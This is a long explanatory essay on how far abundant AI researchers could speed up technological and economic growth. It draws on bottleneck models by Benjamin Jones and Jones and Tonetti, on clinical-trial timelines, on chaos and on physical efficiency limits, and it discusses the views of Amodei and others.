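If easy ideas have run out, more researchers would help, but with steeply diminishing returns. With λ at 1 and β at 3, a single thousandfold increase in effort would eventually make technology ten times as good as it would otherwise have been. If researchers often duplicated one another's work, so that λ was 0.5, it would be only about three times as good. Continued doubling would bring much larger gains. With λ at 1, each doubling eventually adds 26%, so effort that doubled every year would lead to technology improving by about 26% a year. Even with β at 3, progress can be extremely fast for as long as the number of researchers keeps multiplying. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* similarly concludes that if Bloom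 and colleagues are right, an army of AI researchers is exactly what the economy needs.

AI would mostly remove the burden of knowledge, because a company can train a system once and run many copies, whereas every human has to learn from the beginning. In Noahpinion, Smith argues that AI can quickly take in a whole field's literature and combine methods from distant fields. If narrow expertise is a large part of the problem, AI would increase research effort and research productivity would also recover.

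With AI researchers, average ability would no longer fall as research expanded, because the thousandth copy is as able as the first. This would be a larger benefit than a one-time return to the average ability of 1960. Replacing today's researchers with the same number who are as able as those of 1960 would roughly double effective effort. With β at 3, the long-run gain would be 26%, the same as from doubling the number of researchers.

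If the bottleneck is putting ideas to use, unlimited researchers would produce many more inventions, patents and laboratory results but add much less to growth, because better products would still be slow to displace worse ones. Progress would accelerate greatly if defined as knowledge, but might accelerate only modestly if measured by productivity. AI could help ease the bottleneck, but it would have to help with selling and managing as well as research.

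All four predictions treat more researchers as more effort, but researchers are only part of research effort. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, so the 18-fold rise in chip research included more equipment and experiments as well as more people. Adding only researchers might achieve less, especially if they also need more equipment.

### Why superhuman calculation did not speed up growth

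Vinding cites the slowdown as evidence against the idea that human intelligence is the main bottleneck. Computers have been superhuman at arithmetic and memory for decades, and scientists and engineers rely on them more every year. If cognitive ability were the main limit on progress, Vinding reasons, growth should have sped up. Instead, the world economy's average growth fell from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% a year in the 2010s. The performance of the fastest supercomputers has also grown more slowly since some time between 2010 and 2015. Vinding considers each trend weak evidence but thinks that together they give considerable reason to doubt that intelligence is the main limit.

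One explanation is that calculation was only a small part of research. Suppose it took up 5% of researchers' time before computers. Making it instantaneous would let them do about 5% more research. With λ at 1 and β at 3, technology would eventually be less than 2% better, which is too little to notice in the growth figures. Computers could not choose a promising question, interpret a strange result or design the next experiment, so the pace of most research still depended on people.

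But this reply understates what computers did. They also made possible work that nobody would have attempted by hand, such as simulating the weather or laying out a chip with billions of transistors. The time people once spent on arithmetic is a poor measure of this work's value. If such large gains in some cognitive tasks did not raise growth, gains in a few more tasks may not either.

The slowdown also has other causes. World population growth fell from about 2% a year in the 1960s to a little over 1% in the 2010s, which accounts for a good part of the fall in total economic growth. Europe and Japan had also been growing unusually fast after the Second World War, partly by adopting existing technology. Computers may have prevented a worse slowdown. Without them, sustaining Moore's law might have required far more than 18 times as many researchers, though we can't observe what would have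 happened.

Vinding's argument is therefore strongest against the claim that superhuman ability at any important cognitive task will cause explosive growth. It is much weaker against a forecast about AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work in research, because no earlier computer could do that.

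## How far can one abundant input speed up the whole?

If AI gave a cancer laboratory almost unlimited thinking, but its mice still took as long to grow, the laboratory would get results sooner. The speedup would depend on how much of its work was thinking, and on whether extra thinking could make up for the slow mice. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) built a model to quantify this speedup in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*.

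### Research as a collection of tasks

In the model, a research project consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, but machines have taken over some, and "machines" includes centrifuges and telescopes as well as AI. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines so as to progress as fast as possible. It gives a task to a machine only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a researcher would. The speed of progress then depends on three things:

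- the automation share, which is the fraction of tasks that machines perform;
- how productive the machines are at those tasks;
- the complementarity parameter θ (theta), which describes how badly one weak task holds back the rest.

θ determines which kind of average turns the output of single tasks into the output of the whole project. If r is the output at each task, the speed of progress is proportional to

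(mean of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, both with an output of 1, and a machine then speeds up one of them.

| Kind of average | θ | Speed if one task becomes 100 times faster | Speed if it becomes infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 50.5 | No limit |
| Geometric | 0 | 10 | No limit |
| Harmonic | −1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 1 | 1 |

In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Benjamin Jones (2026) warned that AI systems' test scores can make them look more useful for research than they are. He contrasted a student who gets 98% of exam answers right, and does very well because the mark is an arithmetic average, with a rocket that may explode even though 98% of its parts work.

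Computer scientists call the harmonic case Amdahl's law, which relates the speed of a computer system to the speeds of its parts. The pump engineer was also an example of the harmonic case, because faster design alone could never raise the engineer's output above two pumps a year.

### The limit for infinitely productive machines

When θ is −1 and a laboratory divides its budget optimally, each task's share of the spending equals its share of the time. If such a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines in a 12-month project, the machine tasks take four months and the human tasks eight.

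1. The machines become infinitely productive. Their tasks now take no time, so the project takes eight months and progress is 1.5 times as fast.
2. The machine tasks also cost nothing now, so the laboratory can spend that third of its budget on people. It hires 50% more researchers, and the human tasks take five and a third months. Progress is now 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast as at the start.

The same two steps give the general formula. Let s be the machines' share of spending. Because θ is negative, r^θ shrinks to zero as a task becomes infinitely fast, so the human tasks' part of the average is all that remains, and that part is 1 − s of the original. This multiplies the speed by (1 − s)^(1/θ). Moving the freed money to the human tasks multiplies it again by 1/(1 − s). Together they give

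greatest possible speed-up = (1 − s)^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

With θ at −1, b is 1/2 and the exponent is −2, so a machine share of 1/3 gives (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25.

The second step assumes that the laboratory can find 50% more researchers at the same wage and that they get 50% more done. Jones treats wages as fixed partly because research is only about 3% of the economy. Fixed wages are a reasonable assumption for one laboratory. But if every laboratory tried to hire at once, they would compete for the same people, and the gain would stay closer to 1.5 until universities had trained more researchers.

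Most of the gain comes well before the machines become infinitely productive. Making them ten times as productive speeds up progress by a factor of 1.68, and making them a hundred times as productive speeds it up by a factor of 2.04. For very small improvements, the elasticity of progress with respect to machine productivity is s, or about 0.33 here. It falls as the machines get better because the laboratory spends a smaller share of its money on them.

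The value s = 1/3 comes from American and OECD statistics, in which pay makes up about two-thirds of research spending. But the rest includes buildings, chemicals and electricity, which AI cannot replace, so Jones also works out a case in which AI does half of the machine tasks. In that case, infinitely productive AI makes progress (5/6)^(−2) = 1.44 times as fast.

If a 44% speed-up lasted, it would raise yearly productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, and living standards would rise about 50-fold over 150 years instead of about 15-fold. But all of the model's multiples describe the initial speed-up, and Jones notes that this fades if further improvement gets harder. With β at 3, even a 2.25-fold increase in effective research would eventually make technology only 31% better than it would otherwise have been.

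### Taking over more of the tasks

The calculation so far assumes that people keep all the tasks they do now. If AI takes over some of them, the limit becomes (ρ(1 − s))^(−1/b), where ρ is the fraction of their current tasks that people still do. The limit rises quickly as AI takes over more tasks, as the middle column of the table shows for θ = −1 and s = 1/3. Jones gives the figures for 25% and 90%. The last column applies the same reasoning to a case where half of the machine tasks depend on instruments and materials that AI does not improve.

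| Human tasks that AI takes over | Greatest speed-up if all machines become infinitely productive | Greatest speed-up if half of the machine tasks stay as they are |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| 100% | No limit | 36 |

A 225-fold speedup therefore requires infinitely productive telescopes and centrifuges as well as infinitely productive AI. With ordinary instruments, even a laboratory that no longer needed any researchers could go at most 36 times as fast, and only by spending its whole budget on instruments, six times what it spent on them before. If it could not buy more instruments, the limit would be six times its original speed.

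Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast, roughly the acceleration in growth that came with the Industrial Revolution. With θ at −1, AI cannot do this until it takes over about half of researchers' current tasks, however good it is at them. Beyond that point, the productivity machines need falls quickly as they take over more tasks, from about 100 times today's level at 60% of the tasks to about 10 times at 80%.

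Amodei has described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". On these assumptions, such a country would fall short of a tenfold acceleration in any field where most of the researchers' work has to happen outside a computer. Pure mathematics and software design involve little such work, while drug development and particle physics involve a lot. (This is a separate matter from how much the progress in one field adds to the whole economy, where slow sectors can hold back the average again.)

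But taking over tasks brings little benefit if the machines are barely cheaper than people. Suppose machines perform half of a laboratory's tasks. If they also receive half of its budget, they are no more cost-effective than the researchers, and extending them to every other task would not speed anything up. If they receive only a third of the budget, extending them to every task at their present productivity makes progress 2.25 times as fast. (That this is the same number as before is a coincidence.)

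### Is θ really about −1?

These limits are very sensitive to θ. If machines receive a third of the budget and become infinitely productive, the maximum speed-up is 1.5 times when θ is −∞, 2.25 times when it is −1, 3.4 times when it is −0.5 and 86 times when it is −0.1, and there is no limit when it is 0.

Jones takes the value of −1 mainly from a study that he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor published in 2019. They estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. They inferred it from differences among the people who worked on a project. Jones thinks the same principles apply to machines, but there are several reasons to doubt this.

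Human colleagues differ in ability far less than a superintelligence would differ from a human, and a formula that fits a narrow range of ability may fail badly outside it. Teams also don't form at random. A leading scientist who works with weak colleagues may be giving very little attention to a side project, and a poor result would then look like evidence of a bottleneck even if the colleagues did nothing wrong.

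The true θ for machines could also be lower than −1. Two chemists have overlapping skills, so a strong one can partly make up for a weak one, but even a brilliant program can't do physical work such as feeding lab mice. If thinking and physical work replace each other less easily than one chemist's work replaces another's, bottlenecks will be tighter than the estimates from teams suggest.

One of two other, more informal arguments for a low θ starts from disasters. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch because cold weather had made a rubber seal brittle, although the rest of the shuttle was in good order. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory of development, named after the seal. When one failure can ruin everything, θ must be zero or lower.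 But at zero the inputs combine as a geometric average, which has no upper limit, so fragile projects don't prove that the gains from abundant intelligence have a ceiling.

The other argument is historical, and is close to Vinding's point about computers and growth. A computer can run in a minute a regression that would take Jones a lifetime by hand. If θ were high, economics should have sped up enormously as a result, but Jones does not think it did. The same seems true of biology after the microscope. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has left many steps of drug design unchanged. These examples are reasonable evidence against a θ near 1, but much weaker evidence for −1 in particular, because, as Jones acknowledges, nobody has a good measure of how fast economics progresses.

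Experiments could answer this question better. Jones proposes dividing a research job into tasks, varying how well people or AI systems do each one, and observing the effect on the final result. One test already divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks, so at least some fields could try such experiments soon.

### Seventy years of automation in American business

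In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) draw evidence about actual machines from official data on American private business from 1950 to 2023, along with separate figures for agriculture, computers, motor vehicles, retail trade and software. They assume stronger bottlenecks than Benjamin Jones does, with θ at about −2.3, based on many estimates of how easily firms can replace labour with capital. They also point out that the share of income going to computers has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. This is what we should expect if cheap computing can't replace the other things that firms need.

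Because official data do not record which tasks machines perform, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector, such as installing windscreens, and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each period. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% by 2023.

Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving as fast as they did but had not taken over any new tasks after 1950. Total factor productivity growth, which was actually 1.2% a year, would have been 87% lower. The tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that further improvements hardly mattered, and people would have kept doing everything else, with little improvement. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than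 people's productivity at theirs.

Replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. Automation has therefore contributed nothing to growth if we count only the switch itself, but most of it if we include the machines' later improvement.

The 87% is much less certain than it looks. It falls to 57% with θ at −9 and rises to 134% with θ at −1, which would mean that productivity would have fallen if automation had been frozen. If firms automated only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' advantage drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the method can no longer show that freezing automation would have lowered productivity much. Jones and Tonetti themselves call this measurement "heroic". Their January 2026 draft put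 the machines' advantage at 5 points or more, and by March the general figure was 3. They also assume that inventors would have improved the machines just as quickly with fewer uses for them, which seems unlikely.

If the estimate is roughly right, it supports Benjamin Jones's conclusion that the range of tasks machines can do matters more than how well they do a few of them. But it doesn't show that intelligence mattered little, because somebody had to invent the combine harvester before it could take over the harvest, and the 87% doesn't separate the contribution of the inventor's intelligence from that of the steel, fuel and money that went into the machine.

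Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much infinite productivity in a fixed set of tasks would raise GDP today. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1%. If cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, infinite productivity in all of it would raise GDP by only 18%. According to Conversable Economist, Charles Jones gives a similar figure of 19% in a later essay, but for an economy where half of all inputs go to cognitive work. Those numbers imply a θ of about −4, which means even tighter bottlenecks than in Jones and Tonetti's calculation.

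However, the 18% leaves out the second step in the laboratory example, where the freed resources move to the remaining tasks. If the economy could turn its accountants and programmers into whatever else it lacked, GDP would rise by nearly 80%. This is an upper bound, because some of what it lacks is land, machinery and skilled electricians. But it shows that the ease of moving people and money matters at least as much here as the AI's productivity.

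### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks in production and research, and the extra output pays for more research. Ideas still become harder to find, with β at 3. They simulate one future in which machines improve as fast as they have across private business, and another in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

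| | Past pattern continues | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly gain over people | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Yearly economic growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, if machines can do every task |

Infinite income is impossible in reality. It appears in the equations because growth there speeds up without limit, and they leave out whatever would stop it. Newer results in Charles Jones's slides from May 2026 show somewhat faster growth, reaching 13% by 2040 in the second future.

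Both futures eventually depend on whether any tasks will always need people. If 3% of tasks do, growth first speeds up and then falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks but people still had to do the other 5%, output would rise only about 3.6-fold. If the past pattern continues, it will take about 75 years before we can distinguish an economy where machines will one day do everything from one where they never will. So we might learn very little from the next few decades of growth figures about which of the two we live in.

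In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) thinks AI may well speed up growth, but will bring large gains only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. He too points to computers, whose power has grown far faster than productivity.

He adds that harm may come sooner than the benefits, because damaging a single link can be enough to cause it. In the two-task example with a harmonic average, making one task ten times faster raises the total by 82%, while making it ten times slower lowers the total by 82%. Someone using AI to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory would need it to be superhuman at only one thing.

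### Objections to slow bottlenecks

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) accepts Jones and Tonetti's approach as a way to measure past automation but doubts that it can predict AI's effects. In their model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in fixed proportions. Coey argues that in practice firms would aim their research at the tasks that hold them back, since improvements there are worth the most.

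Strong incentives have often failed to speed up slow sectors, though. Benjamin Jones notes that Americans spend far more on restaurant meals than on computers, yet restaurants work much as they did fifty years ago, with cooks in the kitchen and waiters carrying the plates. Anyone who could make restaurant meals much cheaper stood to earn a large reward. But Jones thinks AI may suit the slow sectors better than earlier machines did, because services such as diagnosing patients and drafting contracts are largely cognitive work.

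Coey's second proposal is to add digital workers to Jones and Tonetti's model. The model has two inputs, machines and people, and the number of people grows by only 1% a year. Digital workers would be a third input, which companies could increase as fast as they could invest. If digital workers could do the tasks that now require people, human labour would no longer be the main constraint on growth.

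Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes a similar objection. Jones and Tonetti think some tasks will probably need people for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through the night or rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, mostly because general-purpose robots will learn new jobs the way AI systems already learn cognitive ones. The blogger therefore forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, and thinks Jones and Tonetti's own model would give roughly the same result if it assumed faster automation. Much of this dispute is about how soon machines will be able to do nearly everything, which economic data from before 2023 can hardly settle.

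*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), models AI research separately from other research and reaches a much faster result. In one simulation, complete automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to unlimited growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if machines take over tasks fast enough. That condition is close to Benjamin Jones's conclusion about the automation share, so the two models differ less in how bottlenecks work than in how long they will last.

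A deeper objection is that the list of tasks can change. Jones and Tonetti assume that people can invent new ways of doing each task, but that production always needs the same tasks. Farmers have tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. But many farmers no longer till at all, and instead plant seeds straight into the stubble of the last crop and kill the weeds with herbicide. When one input becomes abundant, people can reorganise the work so that they need less of the scarce one. With unlimited ability to design, the pump engineer might find a pump that takes one month to build instead of six. The workshop could then produce twelve pumps a year instead of two without anyone working faster at the lathe.

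In Benjamin Jones's formula, this would count as higher productivity at the human tasks, which he holds fixed while the machines improve. The calculated limits therefore apply to a given way of organising research, and they should be more reliable over two years than over thirty. Coey makes a related point about single tasks. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, but people often do a task with AI, and a better machine then makes them more productive at the task that was limiting progress.

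Reorganisation can also create new bottlenecks, because new tools can create new work, such as deciding what to look for in large amounts of data. Benjamin Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's observation that computers transformed important parts of particle physics, yet people still perform a large share of its important research tasks.

Even if machines did every task that people do now, a shortage of something else could still slow the whole, and θ would determine by how much, as with the laboratory that could go no more than 36 times as fast. The blog Bayesian Investor argues that θ will cease to matter once human labour is no longer the weak link, but this is true only of the delay that human labour causes. Its author does expect weak links to limit growth after 2030, and thinks they will mostly be things like the supply of energy.

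## Which limits remain when intelligence is abundant?

Even if machines could do all the thinking in research, other things would still hold it back. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), lists five: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws. He rejects both the idea that superintelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

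Some of these limits set a minimum time, some a minimum cost, and some a ceiling that neither time nor money can raise. Amodei adds that many of them are firm at first but loosen later, because intelligence makes it possible to find ways around them, such as a cell test that replaces an animal test.

### Experiments that take a fixed time

A laboratory mouse lives for two to three years, so anyone who wants to know whether a drug makes mice live longer has to wait about that long. A thousand laboratories could test a thousand drugs in that time, but they couldn't get the answer about any one drug sooner. The delays add up when each experiment depends on the result of the last:

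time needed = number of rounds × time per round

A project that needs twenty successive rounds of a three-month animal experiment takes five years, however many animals the laboratory has. A better scientist who chose more informative experiments might need only five rounds and finish in 15 months. If a new test on cultured cells gave the same information in a week, the five rounds would take five weeks. Intelligence can reduce both the number of rounds and the length of each, but learning anything that nobody can deduce from existing knowledge still takes at least one round.

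This is why Amodei expects AI to speed up biology about tenfold but not a hundredfold. He is open to a thousand years of progress happening in five to ten years, but very sceptical that a hundred years of progress could happen in one. These views are consistent because running many projects in parallel multiplies the amount of progress without shortening the wait for the first results.

He bases his tenfold figure on a judgement about talent. He thinks roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, sometimes on small budgets, and many could have come earlier. Biologists knew about the bacterial DNA behind CRISPR in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.

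But biologists spent part of those 25 years collecting data. Researchers first reported in 2005 that pieces of this DNA match the DNA of viruses, an important clue that bacteria use it as a defence. In the 1980s biologists had sequenced very few viruses or bacteria, so even a superintelligence would have struggled to find the match.

Other readers think Amodei is too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asks how anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. This is a fair objection to calling any particular delay irreducible. But we still don't know how long it would take to find a way round, and the search may itself require slow experiments.

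### Data that nobody has collected

Particle physicists have many ingenious theories and too little data to choose between them. If two theories predict the same result for every measurement made so far, reasoning about those measurements cannot show which is true. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except by building a bigger accelerator sooner. The need for data therefore sets a minimum cost as well as a delay. In 2025 the European laboratory CERN estimated that a proposed collider in a 91-kilometre tunnel would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs.

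Old data sometimes contain more than people have noticed. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein explained the difference in 1915 without new measurements. A cleverer physicist might also think of a cheap experiment for which rival theories predict different results, but somebody would still have to carry it out.

Some of the missing data concern what skilled workers do. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, nobody can write down the method because it consists of countless small tricks that different employees know. Smith suggests that AI could learn these tricks from cameras and sensors in the factory. That would depend more on good recordings and fast processing than on exceptional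 intelligence.

### How long it takes to develop a drug

Experiments on cells take days or weeks, and experiments on animals take months or more. A promising drug then goes through three phases of clinical trials. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group, Phase II tests for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase III tests whether this result holds in a larger group. Finally, a regulator reviews the evidence.

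The success rates below come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* and cover 2014 to 2023. The durations are averages for 2011 to 2020 from BIO, the American biotechnology trade group. The last column follows from the success rates.

| Stage | Average duration | Drugs that succeed | Drugs entering this stage per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 47% | 15 |
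| Phase II | 3.6 years | 28% | 7 |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 55% | 2 |
| Review | 1.3 years | 92% | 1.1 |

Only 6.7% of the drugs that enter Phase I reach the market, and the process has recently slowed. It took a total of 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). The time needed to enrol patients rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months, partly because cancer trials, which fill slowly, made up a larger share of trials. The gaps between one trial and the next also grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026*. Better planning could shorten these gaps, since nothing biological has to happen during them.

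If a superintelligence designed only drugs that work, companies would get 15 times as many approvals from the same number of Phase I programmes, but each drug would still take about ten years. Companies would also still need one Phase III programme per approved drug, down from two. Phase III programmes are usually the most expensive, at $50 million to $250 million per drug according to Epistemic AI (2026).

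Even the 15-fold gain assumes that drugs fail because they don't work. Epistemic AI, which sells AI tools to drug companies, examined 3,180 trials that stopped early between 2013 and 2023. The share of late-stage trials that stopped early rose from 11% to 22%, mostly because of business decisions such as mergers and changed priorities. Norstella adds that companies drop drugs that look unlikely to beat competing drugs. If AI produced many more good drugs, companies might do this more often.

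In a recent interview, Amodei speculated that better drugs would let clinical trials finish in about a year. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that he confuses the chance that a drug works with the time it takes to test it. Its main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mostly in older women. Researchers have an unusually good animal model, a rat without ovaries, which loses bone much as women do after menopause. Partly for this reason, 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58% for all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. Phase III trials have had to wait for enough patients to break bones, which takes 10,000 to 16,000 people, three to five years and $500 million to $1 billion.

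Amodei's answer is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and it takes a huge trial to distinguish that from chance. Statistics supports him here. For a trial with two equal groups and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a common rule is

patients per group ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the size of the effect divided by the normal variation between patients. If d is 0.2, each group needs 400 patients. If d is 0.8, it needs 25.

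Stronger drugs would allow smaller trials even for osteoporosis. By a standard formula, a trial of a drug that prevents 35% of fractures needs about 170 fractures to occur, while a trial of one that prevents 70% needs only about 22. The second trial could therefore run for the same length of time with about a sixth as many patients.

Safety testing doesn't shrink in the same way. To be 95% sure that a side effect affects fewer than one patient in a thousand, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people without seeing it. If the side effect takes two years to develop, they also have to follow patients for that long to find it. Trials also get harder as treatments improve. Once doctors have a drug that prevents most fractures, a better one has few fractures left to prevent, so its advantage takes longer to show. Amodei's argument is therefore strongest for the first good treatment of a disease.

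His example of a fast trial is the mRNA vaccines against Covid, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks two months would have been enough. Moderna chose its vaccine's genetic sequence within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, so nearly all of the remaining time went on making and testing the vaccine. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 43,000 people in their trial, and the 170 who caught Covid were enough to show that the vaccine worked, because nearly all of them had received the placebo. Enrolling many people speeds up a trial when an infection is spreading fast, but it would help much less with a disease that develops over twenty years.

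The main way to speed up trials for slow diseases is to measure a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that stands in for the outcome that matters, such as bone density instead of fractures. Asimov Press cites a study of cancer research which found that blood cancers, where regulators usually accept surrogates, attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours, where regulators accept them about half the time. But surrogates can be misleading. In a 1990 trial, fluoride raised patients' spinal bone density by about a third, yet they broke bones outside the spine more often. Researchers usually need long trials to learn which surrogates they can trust. For osteoporosis, they pooled the results of dozens of past trials, and in December 2025 the American drug regulator accepted the two-year change in hip bone density as a surrogate for fractures. For ageing, the trials needed to check a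 surrogate could take decades.

Better drugs also depend on data from people. Asimov Press argues that AI systems have learned mostly from cells and animals, and will need data from many more small, early trials before they can predict what happens in patients. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that AI has so far improved small companies' success in Phase I but not the overall speed of development. Amodei's figure of about a year per drug seems possible for a strong treatment of a disease that progresses quickly. An osteoporosis trial that uses hip bone density as a surrogate endpoint would still take at least two years, and nobody has yet shown that any surrogate is reliable for ageing.

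### Rules and conflicting interests

Asimov Press compares clinical trials to housing in London, where builders have known how to construct homes for centuries but planning rules and local opposition keep housing scarce. Amodei gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as examples of working technologies that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. These constraints cause delay and expense, but people can remove them.

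In February 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, announced that it would normally require one major trial for a new drug instead of two, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has about a 1-in-40 chance of passing one trial by luck and about a 1-in-1,600 chance of passing two. European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals* quotes an industry adviser who fears that regulators will mistake more chance results for breakthroughs. If AI raised the share of drugs entering these trials that work, fewer useless ones would pass by luck, and relying on a single trial would be safer.

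The change may save less time than it seems to, because about 60% of the first-of-a-kind drugs approved over the previous five years had already needed only one study. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) finds that one study has been the most common number since 2017, and total development time was still ten years in 2025. The FDA is also trying to cut some reviews from 6–8 months to 1–2, according to The Scientist's *New FDA Policies for Faster Drug Reviews Met with Mixed Reactions*, but that would take only about half a year off the ten. British reformers have concentrated on an earlier step, setting up trials, and pharmaphorum's *Clinical trial setup times fall sharply in UK* (2026) reports that setup times have fallen by 35%.

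A superintelligence could help by drafting better rules or by finding evidence that reassures a regulator. But persuasion has limits when people's interests conflict. A homeowner who opposes a new block of flats may understand the plans and still not want to lose the view. Better arguments won't change that, though a clever offer of compensation might. An AI could also ignore the homeowner, but Amodei assumes that a well-behaved one would not want to break laws or harm people, so it would accept some delays it could avoid.

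### Chaos and the limits of prediction

In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present grows into a large error about the future. If the error doubles every d days, a forecast stays useful for

d × log₂(largest tolerable error / error at the start)

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, that we know today's temperature to within 0.1 degrees, and that we can tolerate an error of 3.2 degrees. The error reaches that size after five doublings, or ten days. Instruments a thousand times as precise would add only about ten doublings, or twenty days. This calculation assumes a perfect understanding of the weather, so the result doesn't depend on the forecaster's ability.

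In the real atmosphere, small errors grow faster than large ones, so each improvement in precision extends the forecast by less than the one before. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated in 1969 that detailed forecasts would fail after a little over two weeks, however good the measurements. Amodei similarly argues that, for three bodies moving under one another's gravity, even an extremely capable AI could usually predict their paths only slightly further ahead than we can.

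Ability still matters for reaching the limit. In 2023 GraphCast, an AI system from Google DeepMind, beat the best conventional weather model on most measures for forecasts up to ten days ahead, so meteorologists could have been getting more out of their data.

Technology also often needs control rather than long-range prediction. A cyclist can't predict exactly how the bicycle will wobble in ten seconds, but stays upright by constantly correcting it. Chaos can even reduce the force needed for control, because small pushes have large effects. In the early 1980s, NASA's engineers used the chaotic effects of the Earth, Moon and Sun's gravity to redirect an old spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel. Chaos therefore puts an absolute limit on some forecasts without limiting everything people might want to do with the system.

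The limits of prediction are much harder to locate where nobody knows the equations. In Noahpinion, Noah Smith quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think trained people already forecast events like elections nearly as well as possible because chance plays such a large part in them. Smith replies that some systems may look unpredictable only because their patterns are too complicated for a person to grasp. Linguists searched for simple laws of language for decades with little success, and then AI systems learned to use language fluently without them. We can't tell in advance which other hard problems have patterns that AI could learn, as language did, and which will stay unpredictable, like next month's weather.

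### Machines near their physical ceilings

Electric motors often turn 90% or more of the electricity they use into motion. A perfect motor would do only 11% more work than a 90% efficient one with the same electricity, so even the best imaginable engineer could improve efficiency very little. Pumps, hydroelectric plants and power lines also have little efficiency left to gain. Lighting is approaching its limit too. The best LED lamps give about 200 lumens per watt, and no white light can give more than about 250 to 370, depending on how faithfully it shows colours. That leaves less than a twofold gain, after the 900-fold improvement between 1800 and 1992.

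A limit on efficiency doesn't stop a machine from improving in other ways. Electric motors are still gaining power per kilogram, and they could also become cheaper or last longer. But once efficiency has reached its limit, getting more light or motion requires more energy, and usually more machines.

Computing still has a lot of room to improve. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, a total increase of more than 30 billion-fold. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A leading AI chip from 2022 used about 250 million times as much for each arithmetic operation. One operation erases many bits, so the true gap is smaller but still large.

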